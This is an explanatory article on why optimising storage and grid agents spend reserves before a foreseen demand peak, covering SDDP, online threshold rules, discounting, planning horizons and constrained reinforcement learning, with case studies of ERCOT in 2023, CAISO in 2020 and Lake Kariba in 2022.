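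1. In the forward pass, the program draws a random sequence of inflows, runs the reservoirs with its current estimate of future costs and records the levels they reach.
2. In the backward pass, it starts from the last period and calculates, at each recorded level, the expected future cost and how quickly this cost falls as water is added. These numbers define a straight line, or a flat surface if there are several reservoirs, known as a cut.
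3. It adds the cuts to its estimate. At any reservoir level, the estimated future cost is the highest value that any cut gives there.

The method works because future cost is convex in the stock when the costs and constraints are linear. The first units of water save the most and later ones save less, so a line tangent to the cost curve never rises above it. With each round the cuts fit the curve more closely from below, mainly around the levels the reservoirs are likely to reach, so the program never has to examine billions of combinations that would hardly ever occur. The water value is the negative of a cut's slope.

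*A Survey on the Applications of Stochastic Dual Dynamic Programming* (2025) calls SDDP the predominant method for large linear problems of this kind. *Capacity planning of renewable energy systems using stochastic dual dynamic programming* (2023) uses it to calculate separate water values for the six largest reservoirs in New Zealand's power system across 31 historical years of inflow.

Füllner and Rebennack point out that SDDP can converge slowly on large problems. The standard version also assumes that inflows in different periods are independent, which is a problem for hedging because hedging is useful when one dry month tends to follow another. Modellers can add recent inflow to the description of the current state, but each addition makes the problem larger.

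A sophisticated optimiser can't make up for a poor model of droughts either. Affognon and colleagues built their inflow scenarios for Manantali from 660 months of records. At the tenth percentile, which represents dry months, the scenarios were off by 104 percent. In 50 paired simulations, the SDDP policy showed no detectable advantage over its deterministic counterpart in cost or unmet demand. They tested one reservoir in one configuration, so the result is weak evidence about SDDP in Brazil. But it suggests that planners should check how well the inflow model represents dry months before adopting a better solver.

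### When nobody trusts the probabilities

An agent without usable probabilities can follow an online algorithm, which decides on each request before seeing the next. It needs only the lowest and highest values a unit could have, L and U. Researchers judge such algorithms by their competitive ratio, which is the best result possible with perfect hindsight divided by the algorithm's result, for the worst possible sequence of requests. A ratio of 2 means that the agent always gets at least half of the best possible result.

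The classic solution is a rising price threshold. Once the agent has used a fraction z of its stock, it accepts only requests worth at least

L × e^(αz − 1), where α = 1 + ln(U/L).

For the first 1/α of the stock, the threshold is L. For the battery, with L at $80 and U at $5,000, α is about 5.1, so the owner should sell the first 19.5 MWh to anyone who pays at least $80. The minimum price then rises to $384 when the battery is half empty, about $1,790 when it is 80 percent empty, and $5,000 for the last unit.

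The guarantee holds whatever the day's best price, p, turns out to be. With hindsight, the owner could at most have sold the whole stock at p. The agent sells at least until its threshold reaches p, and the minimum prices along the curve up to that point add up to p/α. The owner therefore always gets at least 1/5.1 of the ideal result, or about 19 percent. No online algorithm can guarantee more, according to *Threshold Policies with Tight Guarantees for Online Selection with Convex Costs* (2023). An agent that uses one fixed threshold can guarantee less. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) gives its best ratio as the square root of U/L, which is 7.9 for the battery.

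If the need follows the original bell curve, this protection costs the owner about $1,600 a day on average, because applying the threshold at 3 pm means selling 19.5 MWh and holding 80.5 instead of 92. The worst-case rule makes the owner hold too little here because it has to allow for an evening when nobody needs the energy, even though the owner knows that a peak is coming.

Knowing the timing can help even without probabilities. *Peak-Aware One-Way Trading* (Bibbens, Lechowicz and colleagues, 2026) studies a customer who must buy a fixed amount of electricity by a deadline and pays an extra charge based on the largest single purchase. If prices can fall to zero and the customer doesn't know the deadline, the competitive ratio of any algorithm grows in proportion to the number of periods. With a known deadline, it grows only with the square root of that number.

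Bibbens and colleagues also tested a compromise, in which the customer follows a forecast but a worst-case rule limits the damage if the forecast is wrong. They used historical prices from four US grids and sampled 1,000 24-hour stretches from each. The forecast-guided algorithms came within about 20 percent of the best possible cost on average. The purely worst-case algorithm did worse than buying the same amount in every period. When the researchers corrupted the forecasts, the cost of following them without the worst-case rule rose in proportion to the corruption, while the versions with the rule got worse more slowly. Day-ahead prices were very good forecasts in this test, so the average results make the algorithms that relied on them look better than they would with less accurate forecasts.

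A designer may be able to gain some flexibility without weakening the guarantee. Sang, Sun and Tan (2026), in *Beyond a Single Optimal Design*, studied a related problem in which supply can expand at rising cost. They proved that infinitely many threshold curves achieve the best competitive ratio. Some hold back more for later requests than others, so a designer could use a forecast to choose among them.

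A price threshold does not ensure that any energy is left for the peak, since a brief price spike at 4 pm could empty the battery. Tapia and Dvorkin (2026), in *Reachability Guarantees for Energy Arbitrage*, therefore add a condition: at a set time, the battery's charge must lie within a target band with a chosen probability. They use the thresholds and a model of prices to calculate how likely the battery is to charge, discharge or wait in each period, and then the range of charges it may end up with. This gives a time when free trading has to stop, after which the battery may take only actions that still lead to the target. In tests on historical prices from PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, the chance of reaching the target depended heavily on how full the battery was at the start and when it began trading.

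## Why would an optimising agent spend its margin too early?

An agent that sells its reserve before a peak it knows about is often taking the best action under the objective, planning horizon or forecast that its designers gave it. Other agents have a sound objective but fail to find a good plan.

### Discounting

Suppose the battery owner's peak is further off than this evening but the rest of the example is unchanged. The agent works in five-minute steps with a discount factor of 0.99, which sounds close to 1. If the peak is 500 steps away, or about 42 hours, the agent multiplies the shortage cost by

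0.99^500 ≈ 0.0066,

which turns $5,000 into about $33. That is less than the $80 on offer now, so the agent sells all 100 MWh.

When the peak is only 48 steps (four hours) away, the agent still counts the shortage cost as about $3,090 and holds 89 MWh, compared with 92 MWh without discounting. When the peak is 24 hours away, it holds 68 MWh, and beyond about 34 hours it holds nothing. Someone who tested this agent only on same-day peaks would therefore find almost nothing wrong with it.

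The effect of a discount factor depends on the length of the time step. At 0.99 per hour, a cost 42 hours away keeps 66 percent of its weight. If a designer switches from hourly to five-minute steps for finer control but keeps the same factor, the agent becomes far more short-sighted. Interest rates can't justify such heavy discounting, because at 5 percent a year, $5,000 due in 42 hours is worth about a dollar less today.

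Researchers who train agents to manage storage usually choose high discount factors. *Comparative Evaluation of MILP, MPC, and Reinforcement Learning for Commercial Battery Dispatch* (Hussain, Samar and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.999 per quarter-hour for a battery at a Portuguese business, because a reward one day away then keeps 91 percent of its weight, compared with 38 percent at 0.99. *Adaptive Reliability Reserves for Residential Battery Fleets* (Vemula and Gajula, 2026) uses 0.997 for home batteries in Texas, which leaves 75 percent after a day but only 13 percent after a week.

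Discounting mostly affects distant costs, so its effect is easy to miss close to the peak. *Stochastic Optimal Control Problems for the Cost-Optimal Management of a Standalone Microgrid* (2025) calculated expected costs for a small isolated grid over seven days. At the start of the week, a discount rate of 3 percent an hour cut the largest expected cost from 55.7 to 21.4. In the final hour, even a rate of 10 percent an hour cut it only from 17.0 to 15.6.

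Over a period of years, a battery's owner may prefer to earn money sooner. *Lifetime Profit-Maximising Co-optimisation of Multi-Service Stacking for Battery Storage* (2026) found that higher discount rates favour working a battery harder and wearing it out sooner. That can be a reasonable business decision, but it doesn't justify ignoring tomorrow evening's peak in demand.

### A horizon that ends before the peak

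Many storage controllers use model predictive control. At each step, the controller calculates the best plan for a fixed window of time, carries out the first action and plans again. If leftover energy has no value in the calculation, the best plan is to sell as much as possible before the window ends. *On long-duration storage, weather uncertainty and limited foresight* (Schmidt, 2025) and *Economic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Microgrids* (2026) both prevent this by adding a condition on the charge left at the end of the window.

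Planning again at every step only partly solves the problem. If a controller plans 24 hours ahead and the peak is 42 hours away, its plans don't include the peak for the first 18 hours. If the current price of $80 is the best in the window, the controller sells everything now and has nothing left when the peak enters the window. If a better price lies 20 hours ahead, it waits, and the peak enters the window before the sale. The same controller can therefore pass or fail a test depending on the order in which prices arrive.

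How long the window must be depends on the system:

- *Efficient MPC-Based Energy Management System for Secure and Cost-Effective Microgrid Operations* (2025) found that windows of 6 and 12 hours left a small grid's batteries below their end-of-day target. A 24-hour window was cheapest once the researchers charged for the missing energy.
- *On The Detection of Minimum Forecast Horizon For Real-Time Scheduling* (2025) needed 60 hours to reproduce the decisions of a plan that covered the whole period, using Danish prices.
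- *Grid-Compatible Flexibility from Multi-Energy Systems via Cyclic-Terminal Economic MPC* (2026) needed about two days for a battery to follow its reference plan without an end condition. With a day and a half, it matched the plan only 36 percent of the time in the week studied.

A short planning window can also stop an agent from building a reserve. *Economic Model Predictive Control with Policy-Guided Terminal Ingredients* (2026) simulated a small, efficient battery beside a larger, less efficient one. The standard controller almost never charged the large battery, because the small one was the better choice within the controller's limited window.

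A longer planning window relies on less accurate forecasts. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (de-Miguel-Rodriguez, Vargunin and colleagues, 2026) simulates trading with forecast errors that grow with distance. For a four-hour battery and prices modelled on the Estonian day-ahead market, the most profitable window was 26 hours with near-perfect forecasts, 19 hours with realistic ones and 5 hours with errors ten times as large. However, the study measured only trading revenue, and an owner who adopted the five-hour window would leave tomorrow's peak out of the plan.

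The value a controller places on leftover energy can matter more than the length of the window. Göke (2026), in *Multi-Day Stochastic Dispatch for Power Systems With Long-Duration Storage*, simulated 80 years of a grid with 90 percent wind and solar power, in three zones loosely based on Switzerland, Germany and France. When the controller used a single forecast, windows longer than eight days brought no benefit. With shorter windows, it used about as much gas and left less demand unmet, apparently because the value placed on leftover energy was a better guide than a poor forecast.

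### Planning for the average

Given a single forecast of 60 MWh, an optimiser values the 60th MWh at $5,000 and the 61st at nothing. It therefore holds exactly 60 MWh and runs short on about half of all evenings. Raising the shortage cost to $50,000 would not change its decision, because its plan includes no evening when the need exceeds 60 MWh.

In *Battery-Swapping Station Operation Under Forecast Uncertainty*, Guo, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this at a simulated station where drivers exchange empty batteries for charged ones. The station also sells stored energy to the grid, so each sale may leave a later driver without a battery. Over 120 days, a controller that planned for the average forecast ran short in 135 of 2,880 hours. A controller that used the same forecasting model but planned for 200 scenarios around its forecast ran short in 26 hours and lowered the station's costs by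 1.2 percent.

Scenarios can also make an agent reserve too much. The scenarios that Guo and colleagues generated with a cruder forecasting model covered too wide a range. With them, the station had at most one hour of shortage, but it kept so many batteries idle that it paid nearly 10 percent more than with the better scenarios.

In Göke's simulations, planning on a single forecast left up to 0.080 percent of demand unserved, several times a common industry standard of 0.01 to 0.02 percent. Planning on a branching set of weather scenarios left no demand unserved. The shortfall from using a single forecast depended on how heavily the grid relied on stored energy. With 70 percent wind and solar power, it was only 0.001 percent of demand.

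Planning for the average forecast is sometimes good enough. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control of Charging Energy Hubs with Conformal Prediction* (2025) compared this approach with planning for multiple scenarios at an electric car charging hub over 280 days. Using scenarios reduced costs by only 0.8 percent, probably because the hub could draw on the grid, which made most forecast errors cheap to correct.

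### Too few peaks in the training data

Suppose a dangerous evening comes once a year and a learning agent trains on 500 randomly chosen days. The agent has about a one-in-four chance of never encountering such an evening. If it encounters one or two, they may barely affect a policy shaped by hundreds of ordinary days.

Choosing "typical" days makes this worse. *Stochastic Optimization for Resource Adequacy in Capacity Markets with Storage and Renewables* (2026) argues that shortages come from rare events in which bad conditions persist, and that representative days and small scenario sets include too few of these events. Actively searching for informative cases only partly helps. *Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning* (2025) notes that such methods usually assume the data already contains a few extreme events, and that without any, they search at random until they find one.

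The form of the penalty also matters when the agent rarely incurs it. *Battery Energy Storage Sizing in PV Ramp-Rate Smoothing* (2026) penalised an agent whenever it pushed the battery's power to a new record. The penalty was proportional to the excess over the previous record, because new records are rare and squaring the excess would have given the agent almost no learning signal from moderate ones.

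Vemula and Gajula tested how agents perform outside their training data. The agents traded energy from simulated Houston homes while trying to keep enough for the first five hours of any power cut. The agent they selected kept enough in 96.3 percent of simulated household outages in 2024, the year they used to select it, and in 98.6 percent in 2025. In a replay of Winter Storm Uri of February 2021, which they had kept out of the training, its success rate was only 69.7 percent, compared with 90.9 percent for a simple rule that always kept at least a 20 percent charge. The agent also lost more money than the simple rule.

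Uri was unusual in combining very high prices with widespread outages. Of the 1,826 days from 2021 to 2025, only four had both a price of at least $1,000 per MWh and 250,000 customers without power, and all four fell during Uri. An agent that has rarely seen the two together has little reason to learn that a very high price may warn of an outage. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate it from other possible causes, and the simulated homes did not reproduce Uri's extreme heating demand. The same agent did better than the simple rule during Hurricane Beryl, so the problem was not storms in general. Drawing more training examples from outages was not enough either, since Vemula and Gajula had already drawn about half of them from periods near recorded outages.

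### Small penalties and average limits

If the designer charges the agent $100 for each missing MWh instead of $5,000, the agent will hold 47 MWh, which is less than the average need but the correct amount under that reward.

Designers who don't want to set a penalty for shortages often set a limit on them instead. They usually use a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises its reward while keeping the expected total of another quantity, such as unmet need, below a threshold. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) points out that this still allows individual violations. For the battery, an average limit of 0.5 MWh of unmet need per evening would let the agent leave 60 MWh unmet on one evening in 120 if it met the need in full on the others.

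The agent may also have a reason to concentrate its violations at the peak. It gives up little by holding a reserve on a mild day, but on the hottest afternoon prices are high and selling the reserve brings in the most money. The agent can therefore leave its allowance for violations unused on quiet days and use it on the worst day.

In an example from Tetteh and Fleming's *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026), an agent incurs no cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of another 10, so its average cost is 10, well within a limit of 25. Tetteh and Fleming also tested five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks, and the worst tenth of episodes cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of these agents also broke the average limit, so the range overstates what averaging alone can hide. The clearest case is an algorithm whose cost averaged 19 across all episodes,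 within the limit, but 139 in the worst tenth.

Tightening the limits did not fix this in the navigation tasks studied further. The agents had almost stopped making progress before their worst episodes became acceptable. In simulated running tasks, however, some agents kept both a high score and acceptable worst episodes. None of these tests involved energy, so we can infer little about batteries from the ratios.

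Discounting can weaken a limit further. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the standard limit applies to expected, discounted, cumulative cost. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation 500 steps away counts less than 1 percent as much toward that limit as the same violation now. The paper proposes limiting the highest cost along the way instead.

### Scores that leave out the margin

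Even if the agent's own objective is sound, people may choose between agents using a score that ignores shortages. The cost figure in Guo and colleagues' experiment includes energy and battery wear but no penalty for drivers who find no battery. On cost alone, the controller with 135 hours of shortage looks only slightly worse than the one with 26, and about 8 percent cheaper than the controllers with one hour or none. Guo and colleagues reported shortages separately, but an operator who saw only the costs could easily pick the wrong controller.

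Utilisation measures have the same weakness because they count a reserve as idle stock. If the battery owner judged agents by how much they sold at 3 pm, an agent that sold 40 MWh would score five times as high as one that sold the correct 8 MWh. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a set of simulated power-system tasks, reports rewards and safety costs separately so that violations cannot be "silently absorbed" into the total.

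A score may also reflect the owner's interests but not everyone else's. For example, a battery's trading profit does not include the full value to the grid of having it charged before a critical hour. *Learning Reachability of Energy Storage Arbitrage* (2025) therefore adds a payment for energy that the owner keeps in storage.

### Is the objective wrong, or the solution?

An observer can find the cause by scoring both the agent's actual plan and one that kept the reserve against the agent's own objective, including its discount factor, horizon and penalties. If spending early scores higher, the objective is wrong, and a better optimiser would make the same mistake more reliably. If keeping the reserve scores higher, the agent has optimised its objective poorly.

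Hussain and colleagues' learning agent did the latter. Its reward was the negative of the electricity bill, yet over a year it cost the business €1,284 more than having no battery, so it would have earned a higher reward by leaving the battery idle. A predictive controller with the same cost objective, which forecast each day to be like the one before, achieved 99.2 percent of the savings possible with perfect foresight.

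Hussain and colleagues suggest a lack of forecasts and too little training, which fit the result better than their other explanation. That one partly blames the reward for not explicitly including the future value of stored energy. It is not very convincing, because later savings enter the reward when they occur and a discount factor of 0.999 hardly reduces them within a day.

Retraining the agent is another useful check. Vemula and Gajula trained ten agents with the same method, using five random starting points at each of two penalty levels. The agents kept between 31.1 and 96.3 percent of their backup promises. At the higher penalty, one agent kept the batteries 99 percent full on average and another kept them 11 percent full. Three of the ten both earned less and kept fewer promises than the simple 20 percent rule, so a preference for profit over backup cannot explain their behaviour.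 The variation suggests unreliable training, since a flawed objective alone should have pushed agents with the same penalty in the same direction.

An agent that has only one forecast, or was trained on unrepresentative data, may have the right objective but the wrong beliefs about the peak. In that case, the observer should use realistic probabilities to score both reserving the margin and spending it, then check whether the agent changes its decision when given those probabilities.

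An observer who can't inspect the agent can test it by moving the peak. The table below shows how much of the 100 MWh different agents would hold. It assumes that the battery cannot recharge, that the agent can sell only now, and that the need at the peak has the same distribution however far away the peak is.

| Agent | Peak in 4 hours | 12 hours | 30 hours | 42 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 92 | 92 | 92 | 92 |
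| Discount factor of 0.99 per five minutes | 89 | 82 | 56 | 0 |
| 24-hour window, leftovers worth nothing | 92 | 92 | 0 | 0 |
| Plans for the average need | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Shortage penalty of $100 | 47 | 47 | 47 | 47 |

The observer can tell the last two agents apart by raising the penalty tenfold. The agent with the $100 penalty would then hold 81 MWh, while the one that plans for the average would still hold 60 MWh.

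### When early spending is right

Selling stored energy before a peak is sometimes the best plan. On a sunny June day, Hussain and colleagues' perfect-foresight benchmark emptied the battery before midday to make room for solar energy, which it then used in the expensive evening hours.

The same can be true of the peak 42 hours away. If the battery can recharge overnight for $30 per MWh, selling at $80 and buying back gains $50 per MWh, ignoring losses, so holding 92 MWh throughout would be the mistake. But if the recharge fails, the first MWh of the reserve are worth nearly $5,000 each at the peak, so selling the entire battery is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below about 1 percent.

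There must also be enough time to refill the margin. *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Predictions* (2026) simulates a battery that holds 4 units and can charge by at most 1.5 per period, so a full refill takes three periods. Vemula and Gajula calculated that their slowest home battery could need four hours to charge from its minimum to 90 percent. Of the 41 large outages they examined in six Texas counties, 85 percent began with a weather warning in force, but only about 20 percent had at least four hours of continuous warning.

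A known peak usually gives more notice than a storm, which strengthens the case for selling and refilling. But an agent can make the right sale for the wrong reason. The heavily discounting agent would sell everything 42 hours ahead whether or not it could recharge, so an observer should also test it with charging blocked.

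## What happened when power systems ran short of reserves at a foreseen peak?

Power shortages at a foreseen peak often have causes other than spending reserves too early. At Lake Kariba in southern Africa in 2022, a power company did use its water too soon. But in Texas in 2023 and California in 2020, the grid operators knew the peak was coming and appeared to have a margin. Some of that margin was stuck behind a congested power line, some was probably a reporting error, and some was being sent to buyers elsewhere.

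### Texas, 6 September 2023

At 9:30 that morning, ERCOT warned that reserves would probably be too low between 6 and 8 pm and that there was no market solution (ERCOT, 2023). ERCOT told the state regulator that the sun was setting about half an hour earlier than in early August, which brought the loss of solar power closer to the daily peak in demand (American Public Power Association, 2023).

ERCOT first released its contingency reserve, which it had introduced in June. This capacity can respond within ten minutes and stays out of the normal market until an operator releases it. The reserve's cost is a main theme of Potomac Economics' *2023 State of the Market Report for the ERCOT Electricity Markets* (2024). Later ERCOT also released responsive reserve, which mainly reacts when the grid's frequency falls. Frequency is the number of cycles that alternating current completes each second,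 normally 60 in North America, and it drops when customers draw more power than generators supply.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:57 pm | ERCOT begins to release contingency reserve, up to 2,600 MW |
| 3:06 pm | It calls on non-spinning reserve, up to about 255 MW |
| 5 to 6 pm | Demand peaks at 82,705 MW |
| 6:40 pm | ERCOT begins to limit generators by hand to relieve a crowded line |
| 6:59 pm | It releases up to 1,100 MW of responsive reserve |
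| 7:10 pm | Frequency starts to fall, although the control-room display shows more than 2,000 MW in reserve |
| 7:25 pm | Frequency reaches 59.77 Hz and ERCOT declares a level 2 emergency |
| 7:37 pm | Frequency is back at 60 Hz |
| 8:37 pm | ERCOT returns to normal operations |
| 8:55 pm | It takes back the contingency reserve |

ERCOT (2023) explained the same night that it went straight to level 2 because some reserves are available only in an emergency. The most important was 1,593 MW of demand from large customers who had agreed to let ERCOT disconnect them. Disconnecting them stopped the fall in frequency. ERCOT did not order any controlled outages.

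### Did ERCOT release its reserve too early?

On 6 September, ERCOT began to use its contingency reserve almost four and a half hours before the emergency. There is no evidence that this caused the shortage, and the events of 17 August suggest it didn't. *System Operations Update* (Woodfin, 2023), a presentation by ERCOT's head of system operations, lists every release from 1 August to 15 September. On 17 August, ERCOT released up to 2,620 MW of contingency reserve from 2:41 pm, for just over six hours, and up to 893 MW of responsive reserve at 7:09 pm. The pattern was nearly the same as on 6 September, but no emergency followed. ERCOT released the contingency reserve 24 times in those six weeks, and only one of the evenings ended in an emergency.

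Another reason for doubt is that generating capacity cannot be stored. Leaving a gas plant idle at 3 pm would have saved nothing for 7 pm unless its fuel was limited. ERCOT also had a reason to use the capacity, because at 2:57 pm the amount available to the market was too small for the net load that ERCOT expected ten minutes later.

Releasing reserves early could have done harm by draining batteries. Woodfin and Ögelman (2023), in *Summer 2023 Operational and Market Review*, report that batteries supplied a significant share of Texas's reserves that summer. The list of releases does not separate batteries from power plants, so the released reserves may have included some batteries that then had less charge left at 7 pm. The energy company Enel said that its seven Texas batteries, which can hold 780 MWh, delivered about 524 MWh that day, or two-thirds of a full charge. That does not suggest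 heavy early use, but Enel is only one owner and did not say how much charge was left at 7 pm.

### Power on the wrong side of a line

ERCOT puts much of the blame on a transmission limit. The wind was strong in South Texas that evening and weak across most of the rest of the state, so a lot of power flowed north over a major line. Operators must keep the flow low enough for the line to withstand the sudden failure of other equipment. When the flow passed that limit, ERCOT ordered generators in the south to cut their output by 1,590 MW, and it later disconnected almost exactly that amount of customer demand.

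A grid can have a surplus of power overall and still be short in one region. Suppose the north has 60 GW of supply and 65 GW of demand, and the south has 30 GW of supply and 15 GW of demand. Total supply exceeds total demand by 10 GW. If the line between them can safely carry 8 GW, the north has 3 GW to spare. If the safe limit falls to 4 GW, the north is 1 GW short, though the grid as a whole still has a surplus of 10 GW.

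In *Can Texas stave off its next grid emergency?*, Plautz (2023) quotes the energy economist Ed Hirs asking how ERCOT could claim 97,000 MW of summer capacity and then fail to meet 74,000 MW of demand. The generation trapped in the south accounts for only a small part of that gap. The rest was mostly fading solar power, weak wind and plants out of service.

How much those broken plants mattered is disputed. Jimmy Glotfelty, a state utility commissioner, believed that gas and coal plants that were down in the north were one reason the line became overloaded, and he complained that ERCOT's first report had left them out, according to FOX 4's *PUC hears from ERCOT about what caused Texas' power grid to enter* (2023). That report, filed the day before he spoke, described breakdowns only as a total, which ERCOT said was lower than on the days just before and about normal for that summer. Both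 may be right, because a total doesn't show where the plants were. A 500 MW plant that fails in the north removes power where it is scarce and draws more through the line, while the same failure in the south, behind the crowded line, may hardly matter.

Peak demand alone was a poor predictor of an emergency. On 8 September, demand reached 84,182 MW, higher than on the day of the emergency, but reserves never fell below 4,612 MW.

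### A reserve that did not respond

The transmission limit explains why reserves were tight but not why the frequency fell so far. At 7:10 pm, the control-room display showed more than 2,000 MW of physical responsive capability, ERCOT's measure of the capacity that can react to a change in frequency. In the next few minutes an 80 MW generator failed, a loss that this reserve should easily have covered. Woodfin concluded that the frequency should not have dropped so low if generators had responded correctly and reported correct data.

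Some of them may have had less spare capacity than they reported, and others may have had it but failed to deliver it. Suppose a gas plant that normally produces up to 500 MW can produce only 470 MW on a very hot evening. If it is producing 465 MW and still reports its normal limit, the display shows 35 MW of reserve when there are only 5. Fifty plants with the same error would add 1,500 MW of reserve that did not exist. The error can stay hidden for months because nobody finds out whether the spare capacity exists until the grid needs it.

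ERCOT's operators recognised that the figure was suspect and acted on the falling frequency instead. Frequency is a good check because operators can measure it directly, without relying on generators' reports. A program that monitored only the displayed reserve might have waited, because the normal trigger for a level 2 emergency was then 1,750 MW (ERCOT raised it to 2,000 MW that November). The emergency notice at 7:25 pm gave reserves as below 1,750 MW, which conflicts with Woodfin's account of the display, but the notice may have used the standard wording for a level 2 emergency.

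ERCOT's *2023 Q3 Reliability Monitor Quarterly Report* (2023) repeats a concern from earlier reports about the quality of the data that generators send. After the emergency, the industry committee that advises ERCOT asked one of its subcommittees to review how ERCOT calculates the reserve figure and when it declares an emergency, according to minutes published by ERCOT (2023). The reliability monitor also opened a series of reviews of possible rule violations (ERCOT, 2024). On 14 December, ERCOT gave regulators further details of the frequency drop, according to RTO Insider's *Texas Public Utility Commission Briefs* (2023).

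Batteries raise a related problem, because a battery that can supply 100 MW for five minutes is a much weaker reserve than a power plant with 100 MW to spare. ERCOT's *PRS Report* (2025) recommends an urgent change to how batteries count toward the same figure. Under the existing calculation, operators might not have had enough time to disconnect customers once reserves fell to the level 3 trigger. ERCOT did not present this change as a response to the 2023 emergency.

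Woodfin told a committee of ERCOT's board that ERCOT had "appropriately managed grid reliability" that evening. The evidence supports this for the final half hour, when the operators distrusted a bad number, restored the frequency within 12 minutes of declaring the emergency and avoided outages. But ERCOT was judging itself, and the reliability monitor is also part of ERCOT. His statement also leaves open whether ERCOT should have entered a shortage it had predicted that morning while relying on data it already had reason to doubt.

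### California, 14 and 15 August 2020

California's shortage did reach households. During a heatwave across the western United States, CAISO ordered utilities to cut demand by about 1,000 MW on the evening of 14 August and about 500 MW the next evening. The utilities used rotating outages, disconnecting one group of neighbourhoods for a while and then moving on to another.

On 14 August demand peaked at 4:56 pm, and CAISO got through that hour without outages. Net load peaked at 6:51 pm, as solar power was disappearing, and the outages came around then. The next day demand peaked at 5:37 pm and net load at 6:26 pm. These times are from the *Preliminary Root Cause Analysis* (2020) by CAISO, the grid operator, with the state's utility regulator (CPUC) and energy planning agency (CEC). The three organizations found no single root cause and named three contributing factors: demand beyond what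 planners had prepared for, planning targets that had not kept up with early-evening needs, and day-ahead market practices that made the shortage worse.

The planning problem began long before the heatwave, when California set its targets around the hour of highest total demand. For example, a grid might have 115 MW of resources, including 20 MW of solar, and demand that peaks at 100 MW at 5 pm. Its planning reserve margin is 15 percent, so a planner who checks only that hour would approve it. By 7 pm demand has fallen to 92 MW, but the solar power is gone and only 95 MW of resources remain. The margin is then about 3 percent, and a single failure could use it up.

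The day-ahead market then committed some of the remaining supply to buyers outside CAISO's area. In this market, CAISO's software matches offers to sell power for the next day with bids to buy it. Utilities bid for less power than their customers would need, so the software counted some of the needed power as surplus and scheduled it for export.

Financial trading made the problem even harder to see. CAISO allows convergence bids, in which a trader can sell power in the day-ahead market without owning any and buy the same amount back the next day. This normally helps bring the prices on the two days closer together, but it also means the day-ahead market can contain supply with no power plant behind it.

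Suppose real supply is 100 MW and customers will need all of it, but utilities bid for only 94 MW and a trader offers 3 MW that doesn't physically exist. The software counts 103 MW of supply and 94 MW of demand, so it can schedule 9 MW of exports. The next day, 100 MW of real supply has to cover 100 MW of customer demand plus the 9 MW of exports.

CAISO had a further check, called residual unit commitment, which runs after the market closes. It compares the schedule with CAISO's own demand forecast and commits more plants if necessary. In August 2020, its results wrongly indicated that the grid could support the exports. The software may have correctly solved the problem it was given, but that problem did not accurately describe the grid.

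The outages should not be blamed mainly on exports. The agencies described the market practices as worsening the problem rather than causing it. Cancelling the exports that evening could also have moved part of the shortage to neighbouring areas in the same heatwave.

The agencies criticized themselves more than ERCOT later did. In their letter to the governor, they accepted shared responsibility for outages that Californians had "unnecessarily endured". They recommended planning targets that cover extreme heat and the evening hours, faster construction of new resources, and market practices that reflect actual supply and demand when the grid is under stress.

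### Why operators cut off customers while holding reserves

CAISO still had some operating reserve when the rotating outages began. Using the last of it to avoid them would have left none for sudden failures, which is what the reserve is for. If a large plant or line fails and nothing is ready to replace it, frequency can fall until automatic switches disconnect large blocks of customers. If that doesn't stop the fall, more generators shut down to protect themselves and the outage can spread. Rotating outages are smaller, and operators can decide where they happen and how long they last.

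The comparison is the same as in Littlewood's rule. Suppose using the last 1,000 MW of reserve would prevent an hour of rotating outages, saving customers 1,000 MWh. If a sudden failure then caused a collapse that cut off 40,000 MW for five hours, customers would lose 200,000 MWh. Assuming that keeping the reserve would prevent the collapse and that every lost MWh costs the same, the operator should keep it if the chance of such a failure in that hour is above 0.5 percent and use it if the chance is lower.

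An operator can hardly estimate the chance of a sudden failure during an emergency, and heat makes failures more likely. Reliability rules therefore settle the decision in advance by requiring a minimum reserve for such failures. In CAISO's summer simulations, customers lose power only after all the reserves are gone, but a real control room has to stop using its reserves before they run out.

ERCOT used the same reasoning with its congested transmission line in Texas. Running the southern generators at full output would have raised reserves that evening, but the line could then have overloaded if other equipment had failed.

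### Lake Kariba, 2022

Lake Kariba, on the Zambezi River, supplies a power station in Zambia on its north bank and one in Zimbabwe on its south bank. The two governments manage the reservoir through the Zambezi River Authority, which allocates water to each country's power company every year. According to The EastAfrican's *Power crisis looms in Zimbabwe as main hydro plant shut down* (2022), the Kariba South station generated 70 percent of Zimbabwe's electricity.

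The critical period here was a foreseen gap in supply. Most of the lake's water comes from rain in the upper catchment, and the main inflows were not due until late in the first quarter of 2023, so both countries knew roughly how long the water had to last.

The Authority warned early in November that storage was falling sharply, as Flin (2022), in *Kariba Dam stops power generation to Zimbabwe due to water shortage*, reported. It then held joint technical meetings with both power companies on 10 and 25 November, according to the letter that it sent to the Zimbabwe Power Company after the second meeting. Nehanda Radio (2022) published part of this letter. In another part, which VOA Zimbabwe quoted, the Authority gave its figures:

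- Kariba South had used 23.89 billion cubic metres of water by 25 November.
- Its allocation for the whole of 2022 was 22.50 billion, so it was already about 6 percent over.
- The lake had 2.98 billion cubic metres of usable water left, or 4.6 percent of its full usable storage.

The Authority ordered Kariba South to stop generating until January, when it would review the outlook. Bulawayo24's *Zesa ordered to shut Kariba South till January* (2022) reported that the lake was only 63 cm above the stations' intakes, and that the Authority was reserving the remaining usable water for Zambia's station.

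If Kariba South had used water at a steady rate through the year, it would have passed its annual allocation around 6 November, nearly three weeks before the order. Staying on schedule would have left about 3.6 billion cubic metres more in the lake by 25 November, more than doubling what remained. At its actual rate, the station would have used almost 90 percent of the remaining water by the end of December if no more had flowed in.

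The annual allocation was a reasonable limit, but it did little to control when the water was used. A company can run far ahead of schedule for months without exceeding an annual total. If Kariba South had used water at a steady rate, it would have been about 18 percent ahead of schedule all year. With monthly limits, the overuse would have been clear by February, when a moderate cut could still have corrected it.

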